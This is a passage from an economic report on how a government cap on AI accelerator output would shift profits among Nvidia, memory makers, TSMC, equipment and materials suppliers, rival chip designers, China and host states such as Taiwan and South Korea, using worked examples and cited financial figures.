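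Nvidia is paying some of these higher prices. Kress spoke in August of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and would continue into next year. She expected gross margin to be about 74 per cent in the October quarter (it turned out slightly higher) and to fall to a low of 71 to 72 per cent in the quarter ending in January 2027. A fall from 74.8 to 71.5 per cent would cost Nvidia about $4 billion on the $130 billion of revenue it forecasts for that quarter (own arithmetic). Memory may not account for all of the decline. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Earnings Report* (2026) attributes the small dip in the October quarter to lower margins on the first Rubin systems.

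Most of SK Hynix's profit must have come from customers other than Nvidia. Its third-quarter operating profit was $62.8 billion (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Nvidia's production costs for everything it sold in its own third quarter were about $29 billion, so even if all of that had gone to SK Hynix, it would account for less than half of the profit. SK Hynix attributes the profit to strong sales of ordinary server memory and storage drives as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

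The 80 per cent margin therefore does not measure the rent on HBM. AI companies buy much of the server memory and storage too, but so do banks and retailers. A cap on accelerators would not limit how much of either SK Hynix could make.

### Why memory prices rose faster than TSMC's

According to StatementDog, TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that the company's own wafer supply had become the main bottleneck for AI. TSMC and the memory makers therefore both had more demand than they could meet, from many of the same customers, so the difference in their pricing that year is more informative than a comparison between different years would be.

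TSMC earned more, with its gross margin rising from 59.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC 2025) to 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC 2026). The margin then slipped to 66.4 per cent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to increased shipments from the company's new two-nanometre process.

It isn't clear how much of the rise came from higher prices. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* (2025) said TSMC was expected to be charging more. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026) attributes the gain in the first quarter of 2026 mainly to lower costs, busy factories and a favourable exchange rate. TSMC's revenue figures in US and Taiwan dollars imply that a US dollar bought about 6 per cent more Taiwan dollars in mid-2026 than in the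 third quarter of 2025. Even if TSMC charged entirely in US dollars and paid all its costs in Taiwan dollars, the exchange rate would explain only about two of the eight percentage points (own arithmetic). Prices, costs and busier factories account for the rest.

Memory makers sell products that are much closer to interchangeable than TSMC's processors, and their prices move with the market. In a shortage, a buyer that refuses a higher price may lose its supply to another buyer. TSMC makes each processor to one customer's design and negotiates the price with that customer, so it has no market price to follow.

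Memory makers also have less reason to hold back on price in a shortage, because their customers push prices down in a glut. In 2023 SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won, Samsung's chip division almost 15 trillion won and Micron $5.7 billion in its financial year. Over 2022 to 2024 combined, SK Hynix's operating margin was about 16 per cent, while TSMC's was 46 per cent (own arithmetic). TSMC might have earned more in 2026 by pricing as memory makers do, but it would have risked the stability that made it so profitable in ordinary years.

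Memory makers may be moving somewhat closer to TSMC's business model. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees the industry's boom-and-bust pattern giving way, for now, to a more contracted business limited by supply. If so, SK Hynix would leave more of the rent from a future cap to its customers than it did in this shortage.

### Nvidia's new prices

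Nvidia's margin is falling partly because it is still filling orders priced before its own costs rose. It plans to raise its prices from the first quarter of its 2028 fiscal year, which starts on 1 February 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has not disclosed the size of the increases or which products they will affect. The company expects its gross margin to recover only to 72 or 73 per cent in fiscal 2028.

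Nvidia's margin can fall without the company earning less on each chip. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a margin of 75 per cent. If the cost rises by $3.50 and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, it still earns $75, but its margin falls to 72.5 per cent. Nvidia's forecast would be consistent with passing on the whole cost increase, or even somewhat more.

The size of the price increase matters because Nvidia is also losing sales. In August Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70 per cent. Nvidia would then meet about 85 per cent of demand, as if a cap had cut its sales by 15 per cent. At a 75 per cent margin, it would need to raise prices by about 13 per cent to make the same profit as filling every order at the old prices.

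If the price elasticity of demand is one, a price rise of about 18 per cent would reduce demand to the available supply, and if it is 0.6, the rise would have to be 31 per cent. Nvidia could then profit from the shortage, but only if it charged close to the most that buyers would pay (all own arithmetic). These figures assume that customers' forecasts are honest, but buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough. On the other hand, the 70 per cent growth forecast probably includes some of the price increase. If so, the number of chips will grow more slowly than that, and the shortage is worse than these figures suggest.

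Nvidia also has a financial interest in its customers' survival. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI companies, and it expected about a quarter of the next year's business to come from AI labs it was helping to finance. If it charged these customers the full scarcity price, it could damage its own investments and might have to support them further.

### Growing demand and forced cuts

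These companies grew richer while making more. Nvidia more than tripled its quarterly revenue in two years, and even SK Hynix, which gained most from higher prices, was expanding. Prices rose because demand grew faster than supply. A cap would instead hold output below what the industry could make. The lost sales would be especially costly for Nvidia, since most of its recent gains came from sales growth.

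Demand might also weaken when a cap takes effect. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP in October that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or slower development of new AI models. Governments that capped chips might also restrict AI development directly, as the MIRI draft treaty would, so producers could not count on demand staying at its 2026 level.

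The shortage is nonetheless good evidence of how these companies set prices. Memory makers raised prices quickly and steeply, while TSMC's margins grew more slowly and Nvidia mostly waited for new orders or new products before charging more. If a cap made memory scarce, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would probably collect their share of the rent within months, except where contracts prevented it.

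A cap on finished accelerators, by contrast, would leave memory makers with spare capacity, and they are adding more capacity. SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030, but it is bringing its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 and opening the first phase of a new site at Yongin in 2027.

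## Why equipment makers and materials suppliers would lose

SK Hynix has to fill its new factories with machines, and equipment makers depend on this kind of expansion. A chipmaker's sales depend on how much capacity it has, but an equipment maker's depend mostly on how much its customers are adding. So even a cap that holds chip output at its current level can eliminate most equipment orders.

Suppose chipmakers have machines with a total capacity of 100 units, replace a tenth of them each year and want to expand capacity by 30 per cent. They order 40 units of new capacity, 30 for growth and 10 for replacement. The table compares that order with orders under the three kinds of cap. All calculations in this section are this report's own.

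| | Capacity wanted next year | Old capacity still working | Equipment orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 130 | 90 | 40 |
| Growth held to 15 per cent | 115 | 90 | 25 |
| Freeze | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Cut to 70 | 70 | 90 | 0 |

A freeze reduces equipment orders by three-quarters without reducing chip output. After a cut to 70, chipmakers order nothing for three years, until enough old machines have worn out. Economists call this effect the accelerator principle, which is unrelated to AI accelerators. The effect is stronger when machines last longer. If chipmakers replaced only a twentieth of their machines each year, a freeze would cut orders from 35 to 5.

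There appears to be no published study of how a chip cap would affect equipment makers, but their financial accounts show roughly how exposed they are.

| Company | Latest sales | Share from servicing installed machines | Who buys the new machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7bn, July to September 2026 | 30% (previous quarter) | – |
| Applied Materials (United States) | $10.4bn, quarter to October 2026 | 18% | 58% foundry and logic, 33% DRAM, 9% flash |
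| Lam Research (United States) | $8.2bn, quarter to September 2026 | 30% | 54% foundry, 39% memory (March quarter) |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | ¥1.67tn, April to September 2026 | – | – |
| KLA (United States) | $4.1bn, quarter to September 2026 | 23% (a year earlier) | – |

ASML's sales data are from IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), and its service share is from ASML (2026). Applied's figures are from Zacks Equity Research's *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales*. Lam's are from Lam Research (2026), and its customer split is from MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Tokyo Electron's are from dpa-AFX's *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026). KLA's are from KLA (2026) and AllMind's *KLAC Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. A dash means these sources give no figure.

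The customer categories cover much more than AI chips. Foundries also make phone chips, and DRAM, the memory stacked in HBM, goes into every computer. Packaging equipment is probably the business most closely tied to accelerators. Applied Materials expects its advanced packaging revenue to grow by around 90 per cent in 2026.

### What would soften the loss

Demand for other chips would help most. But AI's share of equipment orders can be far larger than its share of existing capacity, because AI capacity is growing faster. Suppose accelerators use 20 of the 100 units of capacity, and 20 of the 30 units chipmakers want to add are for accelerators. If governments freeze only accelerators, which use a fifth of the industry's capacity, equipment orders fall by half, from 40 units to 20.

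These proportions are invented, but growth outside AI seems weak. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, expects spending on older production processes outside China to grow little in 2026 but more in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits*.

A cut in accelerator output would also free machines for making other chips. If accelerator capacity had to fall from 20 to 14 and chipmakers could switch the surplus machines to other products, total orders would be only 14. Switching is plausible at TSMC because its advanced processes share most of their tools.

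Service income is steadier, since every running machine needs spare parts and repairs, but the shares in the table overstate it. ASML's figure includes upgrades, some of which customers buy to get more wafers out of existing machines and wouldn't need under a freeze. Lam's includes upgrades too, along with new machines for older processes. Service can also be less profitable than selling machines. Applied's operating margin on services was 30.5 per cent in its latest quarter, against 39 per cent on machines. Lam's managers, however, have said that its support business is more profitable than the company's average, according to Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

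Chipmakers also buy machines to change what they make. A cap on wafers would push TSMC towards its newest process, so it might replace a fifth of its machines each year instead of a tenth. Under a freeze, it would then order 20 machines a year for every 100 it owns, instead of 10. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung and TSMC committed to using ASML's next-generation lithography machines, known as High NA. The MIRI draft treaty would probably remove much of this demand, because it restricts research into better fabrication.

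The table estimates how these cases would affect Lam's profit by applying the falls in orders from the examples to its September quarter. It holds gross margin at 52.3 per cent and research and overhead costs at $1.02 billion. In the last row, support income falls with the number of machines in use.

| $ billion per quarter | New machines | Support | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.73 | 2.49 | 3.28 |
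| Accelerators frozen | 2.87 | 2.49 | 1.78 |
| All chips frozen | 1.43 | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| All chips cut to 70 | 0 | 1.74 | −0.11 |

Lam could reduce its losses by cutting research and staff, but its gross margin would probably fall as its own factories had less work. The opposite happened at Applied this year, when a 64 per cent rise in machine sales lifted its operating margin on machines from 29.6 to 39 per cent.

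### Notice and timing

Equipment makers would start to lose sales before a cap took effect. Applied Materials' main customers give it forecasts for the next eight quarters, and some of ASML's customers want to place orders for delivery in 2029 or even 2030. A chipmaker that expected a freeze in 2029 would have little reason to take delivery of extra machines in 2028.

This puts equipment makers at odds with chipmakers. Chipmakers want long notice of a cap so that they can avoid building factories they can't use, but equipment makers earn money by selling the tools for those factories. Equipment makers would be better off with a sudden cap that left existing orders binding, although their customers might then struggle to pay.

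Equipment makers have a lot of orders to lose. *Applied Materials-Aktie*, an article on a German investment site, reports that Applied is tracking more than 20 new factories and line extensions for 2027. Reuters' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026) reports that Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, expects demand for wafer-making equipment to rise by more than 30 per cent that year. Lam puts the 2027 market above $200 billion. In July it estimated that the 2026 market would be in the low $150 billion range, according to Rivkin's *LAM Research (LRCX:NASDAQ)*.

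Equipment makers are expanding to meet this demand. ASML had already planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent for 2028 and is looking for ways to add more. Lam hired about 1,900 people in a single quarter. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, said that demand is growing faster for some of Lam's suppliers than for Lam itself. A freeze would hurt those suppliers in the same way, because an equipment maker whose orders are collapsing needs no extra capacity.

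### Could ASML charge more?

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so it might try to recover its losses by raising prices. In the freeze example, it would sell 10 machines instead of 40. Starting from its latest gross margin of 57.5 per cent, it would have to charge about 2.7 times as much per machine to earn the same gross profit. Chipmakers could use their scarcity rent to pay the higher price, but most could put off buying new machines by repairing old ones.

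Chipmakers would find it harder to avoid higher service charges. If ASML earned 30 per cent of its revenue from service and its machine sales fell by three-quarters, doubling its service charges would roughly make up for the lost gross profit. Based on ASML's second-quarter revenue, that would cost its customers about €2.8 billion more a quarter. They could afford it, since SK Hynix's third-quarter operating profit alone was many times that amount.

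ASML would still have reasons to limit its prices. Contracts presumably fix some of its service prices, competition authorities might object to increases, and chipmakers with idle machines could strip them for parts. ASML also doesn't seem to charge all it could now. It expects its planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, yet its gross margin is well below Nvidia's.

The other four companies have less room to raise prices. Applied, Lam and Tokyo Electron compete with one another in several kinds of machine, and if orders collapsed they would be more likely to cut prices to fill their factories. KLA, which specialises in inspection, may be better able to keep its prices up.

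If governments instead limited chip output by rationing new lithography machines, ASML could collect scarcity rent, because chipmakers would still want to expand and would bid against each other for the few machines on sale. Under a cap on chips, by contrast, a machine beyond what the quota requires would be worth almost nothing to its buyer. Rationing machines would be a slow way to limit chips, though, because the machines already installed would keep running.

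### The 2023 memory slump

Memory makers lost heavily in 2023 and cut their investment. Revenue at Lam, which sells much of its equipment to them, fell 14 per cent, from $17.4 billion in the financial year to June 2023 to $14.9 billion in the next. These figures are from Belcourt's *LRCX -- FQ2 FY2026 Earnings Review*, an unofficial summary that labels them as calendar years, although they match Lam's financial years. Revenue recovered to $18.4 billion in the year to June 2025 and reached $23.2 billion the following year, according to Quartr's *Lam Research (LRCX) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

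The 14 per cent drop covers all of Lam's business, including service and sales to foundries, so its sales of new machines to memory makers may have fallen much further. Belcourt does not say what caused the drop.

The slump is only a partial guide to a cap, because memory prices had collapsed and a cap would raise chip prices. The collapse hurt chipmakers even more than their suppliers, and SK Hynix's revenue fell by 26 per cent in 2023. The recovery is a closer comparison because memory prices were rising. SK Hynix's revenue doubled in 2024, yet Lam's weak year lasted until the middle of 2024, so higher memory prices evidently did not bring equipment orders back at once. Lam's orders did come back, because memory makers had only postponed their expansion, but a lasting freeze would prevent that expansion.

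### Export controls

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have already made their equipment companies give up sales by restricting what they may ship to China. In October 2025 ASML warned that its Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026 from the high levels of the previous two years, according to TheFly's *ASML reports Q3 EPS EUR 5.49 vs EUR 5.28 last year*. A year later it expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales.

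The American companies' figures are less clear. In October 2025 Lam predicted that China would fall below 30 per cent of its revenue, mainly because of new export limits, according to a summary published with the *Earnings call transcript*. China's share was 26 per cent in the June 2026 quarter but 35 per cent in the September quarter, though Lam expects a sharp fall in December. Applied's sales in China rose by about 35 per cent to $2.64 billion over the year to October, but China's share of its revenue slipped from 29 to 25 per cent because sales elsewhere grew faster.

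Equipment makers have kept growing despite export controls, but that growth is little guide to how they would fare under a cap. When equipment makers lost Chinese orders, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea were buying as many machines as they could get. A cap covering those countries would remove these replacement customers.

If China stayed outside the cap and its chipmakers expanded, they would want more machines. Selling to them would reduce the equipment makers' losses but defeat the purpose of the cap, so the three governments would probably tighten their export controls. The equipment makers could then lose both Chinese orders and most of their growth elsewhere.

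### Materials and substrates

Materials suppliers would lose much less than equipment makers. Chipmakers use up wafers, gases and coatings with every batch, so sales of these materials follow the level of output. The same is true of substrates, the boards that carry the processor and memory inside a package. In the first example, a freeze keeps these sales at 100, and a cut to 70 reduces them by 30 per cent, with no three-year gap. In the first year of the freeze, sales are 23 per cent lower than they would have been without it.

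Materials suppliers might sell more per accelerator under a cap on the number of chips, because it would encourage larger chips, which take more silicon and a larger substrate. A cap on wafers would directly limit sales of blank wafers.

Some materials suppliers are close to being monopolists. The Japanese company Ajinomoto, for example, makes most of the insulating film used in the substrates of advanced processors. Such a supplier is well placed to raise its price because its product is essential and accounts for very little of an accelerator's cost. Suppose a cap cuts output from 60 accelerators to 20 and, on the earlier demand curve, creates a rent of 60 on each. A sole supplier that used to charge 1 per accelerator could keep its revenue the same by charging 3. Its customers would still keep 58 of the rent on each accelerator, and they would still buy enough material for all 20.

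But such a supplier could probably charge far more today, because a chip designer with margins as high as Nvidia's would not give up a sale over the price of a film. The supplier may keep its price down so that customers don't look for a substitute, or because makers of cheaper chips use the same material and would buy less of it at a higher price. Both reasons would remain under a cap, though a supplier that had lost volume could more easily justify an increase.

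Companies with several close competitors, such as the makers of silicon wafers, would have more trouble. A deep cut would leave them all with spare capacity, and they would be more likely to undercut each other than to raise prices. Japan has the most at stake in materials because it has the two largest wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, and several leading producers of the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography.

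## How a cap would be divided among Nvidia, AMD, custom chips and newcomers

Chip designers could profit from a cap more easily than equipment makers, but some would still lose. Each designer would compare its quota and the new price with the sales and price it expected without a cap.

Suppose a leader sold 40 accelerators last year and a rival sold 10. This year the leader expects to sell 40 again, while the rival expects to sell 20 because it has a better chip coming. Each accelerator costs 20 to make, and on the earlier demand curve the price would be 40. The government instead freezes output at last year's total of 50, which raises the price to 50, and gives each company its old share. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

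| | Expected sales | Profit without a cap | Quota | Profit under the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40 | 800 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Rival | 20 | 400 | 10 | 300 |
| Total | 60 | 1,200 | 50 | 1,500 |

The freeze raises the profit on each accelerator from 20 to 30, so a company gains only if its quota is more than two-thirds of the sales it expected. With a quota of 14 instead of 10, the rival would earn 420 and the leader would still earn 1,080. Whenever a cap raises total profit, some division of the quotas leaves every producer better off. The government can find that division only if it knows what each company would have sold without the cap, and every company has reason to exaggerate that figure.

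Nvidia and Google resemble the two companies in the example. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 15.8 million accelerators in 2026 and 26 million in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's shipments to grow by 11.7 per cent and Google's by 134 per cent, to more than 8 million. If governments froze every designer at its 2026 volume, Nvidia would lose about a tenth of its expected 2027 shipments and Google more than half.

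With a gross margin of 75 per cent, Nvidia would break even under that freeze if prices rose by 9 per cent. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs at a margin of perhaps 60 per cent, would need a rise of 80 per cent. If the elasticity of demand is one, prices would rise by about 65 per cent, so Nvidia would gain a great deal and Broadcom would lose. These figures depend on forecasts that can change quickly. DIGITIMES, for example, expected Nvidia to grow by 18.2 per cent until the United States tightened its export rules.

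### Shares of output

Nvidia's market share depends heavily on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the most detailed public estimates of each designer's sales. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides AI chip revenue by estimated prices. For Google, it starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates what Google pays per TPU. Its Amazon figure relies on Amazon's statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and its Huawei figure relies on outside analysts.

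Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips' computing power in H100-equivalents, based on peak 8-bit operations per second. A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

| Designer | Spending on chips, 2025 | Computing power | Number of chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 86% | 62.5% (April–June 2026) | 49% |
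| Google with Broadcom | 7% | 25.4% (April–June 2026) | 22% |
| AMD | 4% | – | – |
| Amazon | 3% | 7% (2025) | – |
| Huawei | – | 5% (2025) | – |
| Cambricon (China) | under 1% | under 1% (2025) | – |

The 2026 shares of computing power come from Epoch AI, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The other figures are calculated from Epoch AI's and DIGITIMES' estimates. The spending column covers roughly nine months and leaves out Huawei. The shares of computing power come from different periods, so their sum isn't meaningful.

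Nvidia's share of spending is much larger than its share of computing power because it charges far more for a chip than the chip costs to make. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which on paper has two-thirds of the computing power of an H100 that sells for more than $20,000. The earlier figure of 86 per cent for the largest firm is close to Nvidia's share of spending, so it overstates Nvidia's share of output. If output is the right measure, the industry is further from monopoly than that figure suggests, and a cap has more room to raise total profit.

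Other measures would favour Nvidia. Epoch AI has an index that takes account of memory and connections between chips to estimate how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of the world's capacity on this index, but only 50 per cent of peak computing power. The index is theoretical, and in one test a Blackwell system achieved about half the predicted speed. Nvidia would still have good reason to argue for using it to set quotas.

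### Three ways to divide the quotas

The simplest method is to set each designer's quota in proportion to its past output. This favours established companies whose growth is slowing, above all Nvidia. On DIGITIMES' figures, moving the base year from 2026 to 2027 would cut Nvidia's share of the quotas from 49 to 33 per cent. Under a cap of 20 million chips a year, Nvidia's quota would shrink by about 3 million chips.

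A single bad quarter could also greatly reduce a company's share of the cap. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's revenue from AI chips fell from about $1.8 billion at the end of 2024 to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025, because of export controls and weak demand for one of its chips. A new generation of chips then raised revenue to about $2 billion. AMD would want governments to base its share on its best year, or on an average over several years.

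Governments could instead base quotas on the foundry and memory capacity that designers have already contracted for. This would help growing companies, provided they were big enough to reserve capacity. Nvidia would do well because of its large CoWoS bookings, and so would Google. A DIGITIMES analyst says that Google's volumes let it secure manufacturing, packaging and substrates in Taiwan through its partners Broadcom and MediaTek, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have design or supply problems. These quotas would also spare designers from paying for components they could no longer use.

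Dividing the cap according to customer contracts would give a different result. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) describes a JPMorgan count of the computing deals that large AI laboratories have announced for 2026 and later, measured by electrical capacity. Nvidia has 28 per cent, Broadcom's custom chips 23, AMD 18, Amazon 16 and Google 14. AMD's share is more than four times its share of 2025 spending, largely because of a deal with OpenAI. But these deals run over several years, and some may never be completed. Announcing a deal to claim a quota would also cost a company less than signing a supply contract with a large deposit.

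The third option is to reserve part of the quota for newcomers. This would help start-ups such as Cerebras, and perhaps Microsoft and Meta, whose own chips are still minor. Epoch AI thinks that chips from all the designers it doesn't track probably account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The table applies each method to the two-company example.

| Method | Leader's profit | Rival's profit | Newcomer's profit |
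|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| Past output | 1,200 | 300 | 0 |
| Contracted capacity (40 and 20) | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Past output, with a tenth reserved | 1,080 | 270 | 150 |

A reserve for newcomers is hard to size because their plans are unreliable. Intel forecast that it would sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, but it seems to have fallen well short, and it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. If newcomers can't use their quotas, the cap becomes tighter than governments intended. If quotas can be sold, some newcomers may apply for them only to resell them. Established companies could also buy newcomers. Nvidia has effectively taken over Groq, one of the better-known start-ups.

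If all designers could trade quotas, the initial division would no longer determine who makes the chips. A company with a better design could buy quota from a weaker one, as the rival in the example would if its new chip were worth enough. But the buyer would have to pay for the quota, so the initial division would still determine who got much of the rent.

### The race to build a record

If companies know that quotas will be based on past output, they have reason to produce as much as possible before the deadline. Suppose the government announces a cap of 50 for next year, to be divided according to this year's output, which would otherwise be 40 for the leader and 10 for the rival. By making one more accelerator, the rival would add about 0.8 to its quota. Each unit of quota earns 30 a year, so the extra accelerator would bring in nearly 120 over five years. Since it costs only 20 to make,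 the rival would profit from making it even if nobody bought it.

The leader gains less from each extra accelerator because it already has most of the quota, but it would still earn about 30 over five years. If both companies double their output, their shares end up where they started. They will have spent money on extra accelerators that may not sell at a profit and that will compete with the ones they sell under the cap. The world will also have more computing power, which the cap was meant to limit.

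Memory and packaging are scarce at present, so a designer racing to make more chips before the cap began would have to outbid others for them, and some of the future rent would go to suppliers in advance. If designers' production records were measured by the number of chips, they could also switch to smaller ones. Google pays about $4,100 for a sixth-generation TPU and $12,000 for a seventh-generation one, so spending the same money on the older model would add nearly three times as many chips to its record.

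Governments can prevent the race by choosing a period that ended before anyone expected a cap, but old records quickly become a poor guide in such a fast-growing industry. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a two-year-old record describes an industry with about a sixth of today's output. Fast-growing companies would demand a later period, much as some OPEC members demand higher baselines when they add oil capacity.

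### Companies that make chips and buy them

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly to use them or rent them out, and they also buy from Nvidia. A higher chip price makes their own chips more valuable but raises the cost of the chips they buy.

Suppose a cloud company uses 10 accelerators. It has 6 made to its own design for 20 each and buys the other 4 for 40 each, for a total of 280. A cap then raises the market price to 50 and limits the company to 5 chips of its own design. It must now buy the other 5, which raises its total to 350. A competitor that buys all 10 pays 500 instead of 400. If both can charge their customers 10 more for the use of each accelerator, the first company's profit rises by 30 and the second's stays the same. So a cloud company with its own chips might accept a cap that raises its costs, because it raises some competitors' costs more.

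Google is in the best position to benefit. Epoch AI found that Google's TPUs gave it more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. According to Tunguz, it also began selling complete TPU systems to other companies' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, so it could charge them the higher prices that a cap would cause. But every TPU it sold would leave one fewer for its own services. Meta and Microsoft are closer to ordinary chip buyers. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but Epoch AI believes most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's power.

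A law would also have to specify who owns the quota for a custom chip. Google designs the TPU's architecture, while Broadcom does the detailed physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that a seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom about $5,000. If Google held the quota, it could threaten to move more of its business to MediaTek. If Broadcom held it, Broadcom could charge Google far more than $12,000, or use the quota for another customer. Amazon would have less to fear from its design partners, because it owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and does more of the work itself.

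### What China might demand

Chinese designers use a largely separate supply chain, because American rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for them. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes chips for them on an older process, and export controls also limit their supply of high-bandwidth memory. A cap enforced only at TSMC and the three big memory makers would therefore leave much of China's output uncapped.

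China's share of AI chip output is larger by number of chips than by computing power. Huawei and Cambricon produced about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, on Epoch AI's estimates. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reports estimates from the research firm IDC that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 47 per cent of the Chinese market, or about 940,000 chips. That is about 12 per cent of the world total for six months, taken as half of DIGITIMES' figure for the year.

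China could also ask for a quota that reflects how much computing its companies want. DIGITIMES estimates that Chinese customers account for 15 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre business once smuggled chips, overseas data centres and remote rentals are included, though Nvidia's accounts show only 2.2 per cent. Chinese negotiators would probably argue that past output is an unfair basis for quotas because American export controls held down China's production.

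Whether a frozen share would hurt China depends on how fast its factories improve. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calculates that even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. If he is right, a share frozen at the 2025 level would be more than China could otherwise expect. McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls, which a low forecast would support, but Huawei's shipments in early 2026 were slightly above his middle forecast and well below his aggressive one. Chinese companies are more optimistic. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025 and aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026.

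The MIRI draft treaty would need China's consent to any cap, so China could hold out for far more than 5 per cent of the quotas. If it won 20 per cent of the quotas but could make only 5 per cent of the chips, much of its quota would go unused. If quotas were tradable, China could sell the unused part to Nvidia or AMD and collect rent on chips it had no part in making.

### A limit shared by Nvidia and AMD

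In March 2026 American officials were considering a limit on chip exports that would have made Nvidia and AMD share a quota. According to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, each Chinese company could have bought up to 75,000 H200s, and AMD's similar MI325 would have counted towards the same limit. Total exports could still have reached a million chips, but only with at least 14 customers, and most applications came from a few large companies.

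Neither Nvidia nor AMD would have owned any part of this quota. If Alibaba bought 20,000 MI325s, Nvidia could sell it at most 55,000 H200s. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted more than twice the limit, so each unit of the allowance would have been valuable. Nvidia and AMD could each have charged a scarcity price if they had separate quotas, but under a shared limit on each customer, they would have had to compete for sales, and the customer could have kept much of the rent.

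The limit would also have changed how customers compared the two chips. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's MI325X sold for $10,000 to $20,000 in 2025, and Nvidia's H100 and H200 for $22,000 to $30,000. A customer with a fixed budget might choose AMD to get more chips, but one with a fixed number of places would pay more for the better chip if the extra performance was worth the difference in price. AMD might have had to offer discounts to win places, but the worldwide shortage gave both companies other buyers, so they had less reason to cut prices.

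## What Taiwan, South Korea and other host states would gain

Governments would share in a scarcity rent even if they gave all the quotas to companies. They tax profits, dividends and staff bonuses, and Taiwan's government owns part of TSMC. They could also tax exports. But foreigners own much of TSMC and SK Hynix, so a large part of the rent would go abroad.

### Where 100 of extra profit would go

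Suppose a cap adds 100 to TSMC's or SK Hynix's operating profit before bonuses, and the company eventually pays out everything left after tax as dividends.

Staff receive their share of earnings first, as bonuses. The Bank of Korea expects Samsung and SK Hynix to pay about 60 trillion won in bonuses in early 2027 (박, 2026, *한은 "반도체 호황, 내년 소비로 확산"…삼성·하이닉스 성과급 60조원 전망*). That is slightly less than a tenth of the 638 trillion won that analysts expect the two companies to earn in 2026 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Tax revenue estimated to hit record high in 2026 on chip boom*). The calculation therefore allots 10 percent of earnings to staff at both companies.

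South Korea taxes profits above 300 billion won at 25 per cent, according to KBS World's *Assembly to Hike Corporate Taxes in 2026* (2025), and local governments add a surcharge of a tenth of that tax. Taiwan's rate is 20 per cent. The calculation also assumes that foreigners own 70 per cent of TSMC and 53 per cent of SK Hynix, close to recent levels, and that Taiwan's state development fund owns 6 per cent of TSMC. It assumes a tax on dividends paid abroad of 21 per cent in Taiwan and 15 per cent in South Korea.

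| Who receives the 100 | TSMC | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, as bonuses | 10 | 10 |
| Government, as corporate tax | 18 | 25 |
| Government, as tax on foreigners' dividends | 11 | 5 |
| State development fund | 4 | – |
| Other domestic shareholders | 17 | 31 |
| Foreign shareholders, after tax | 40 | 29 |

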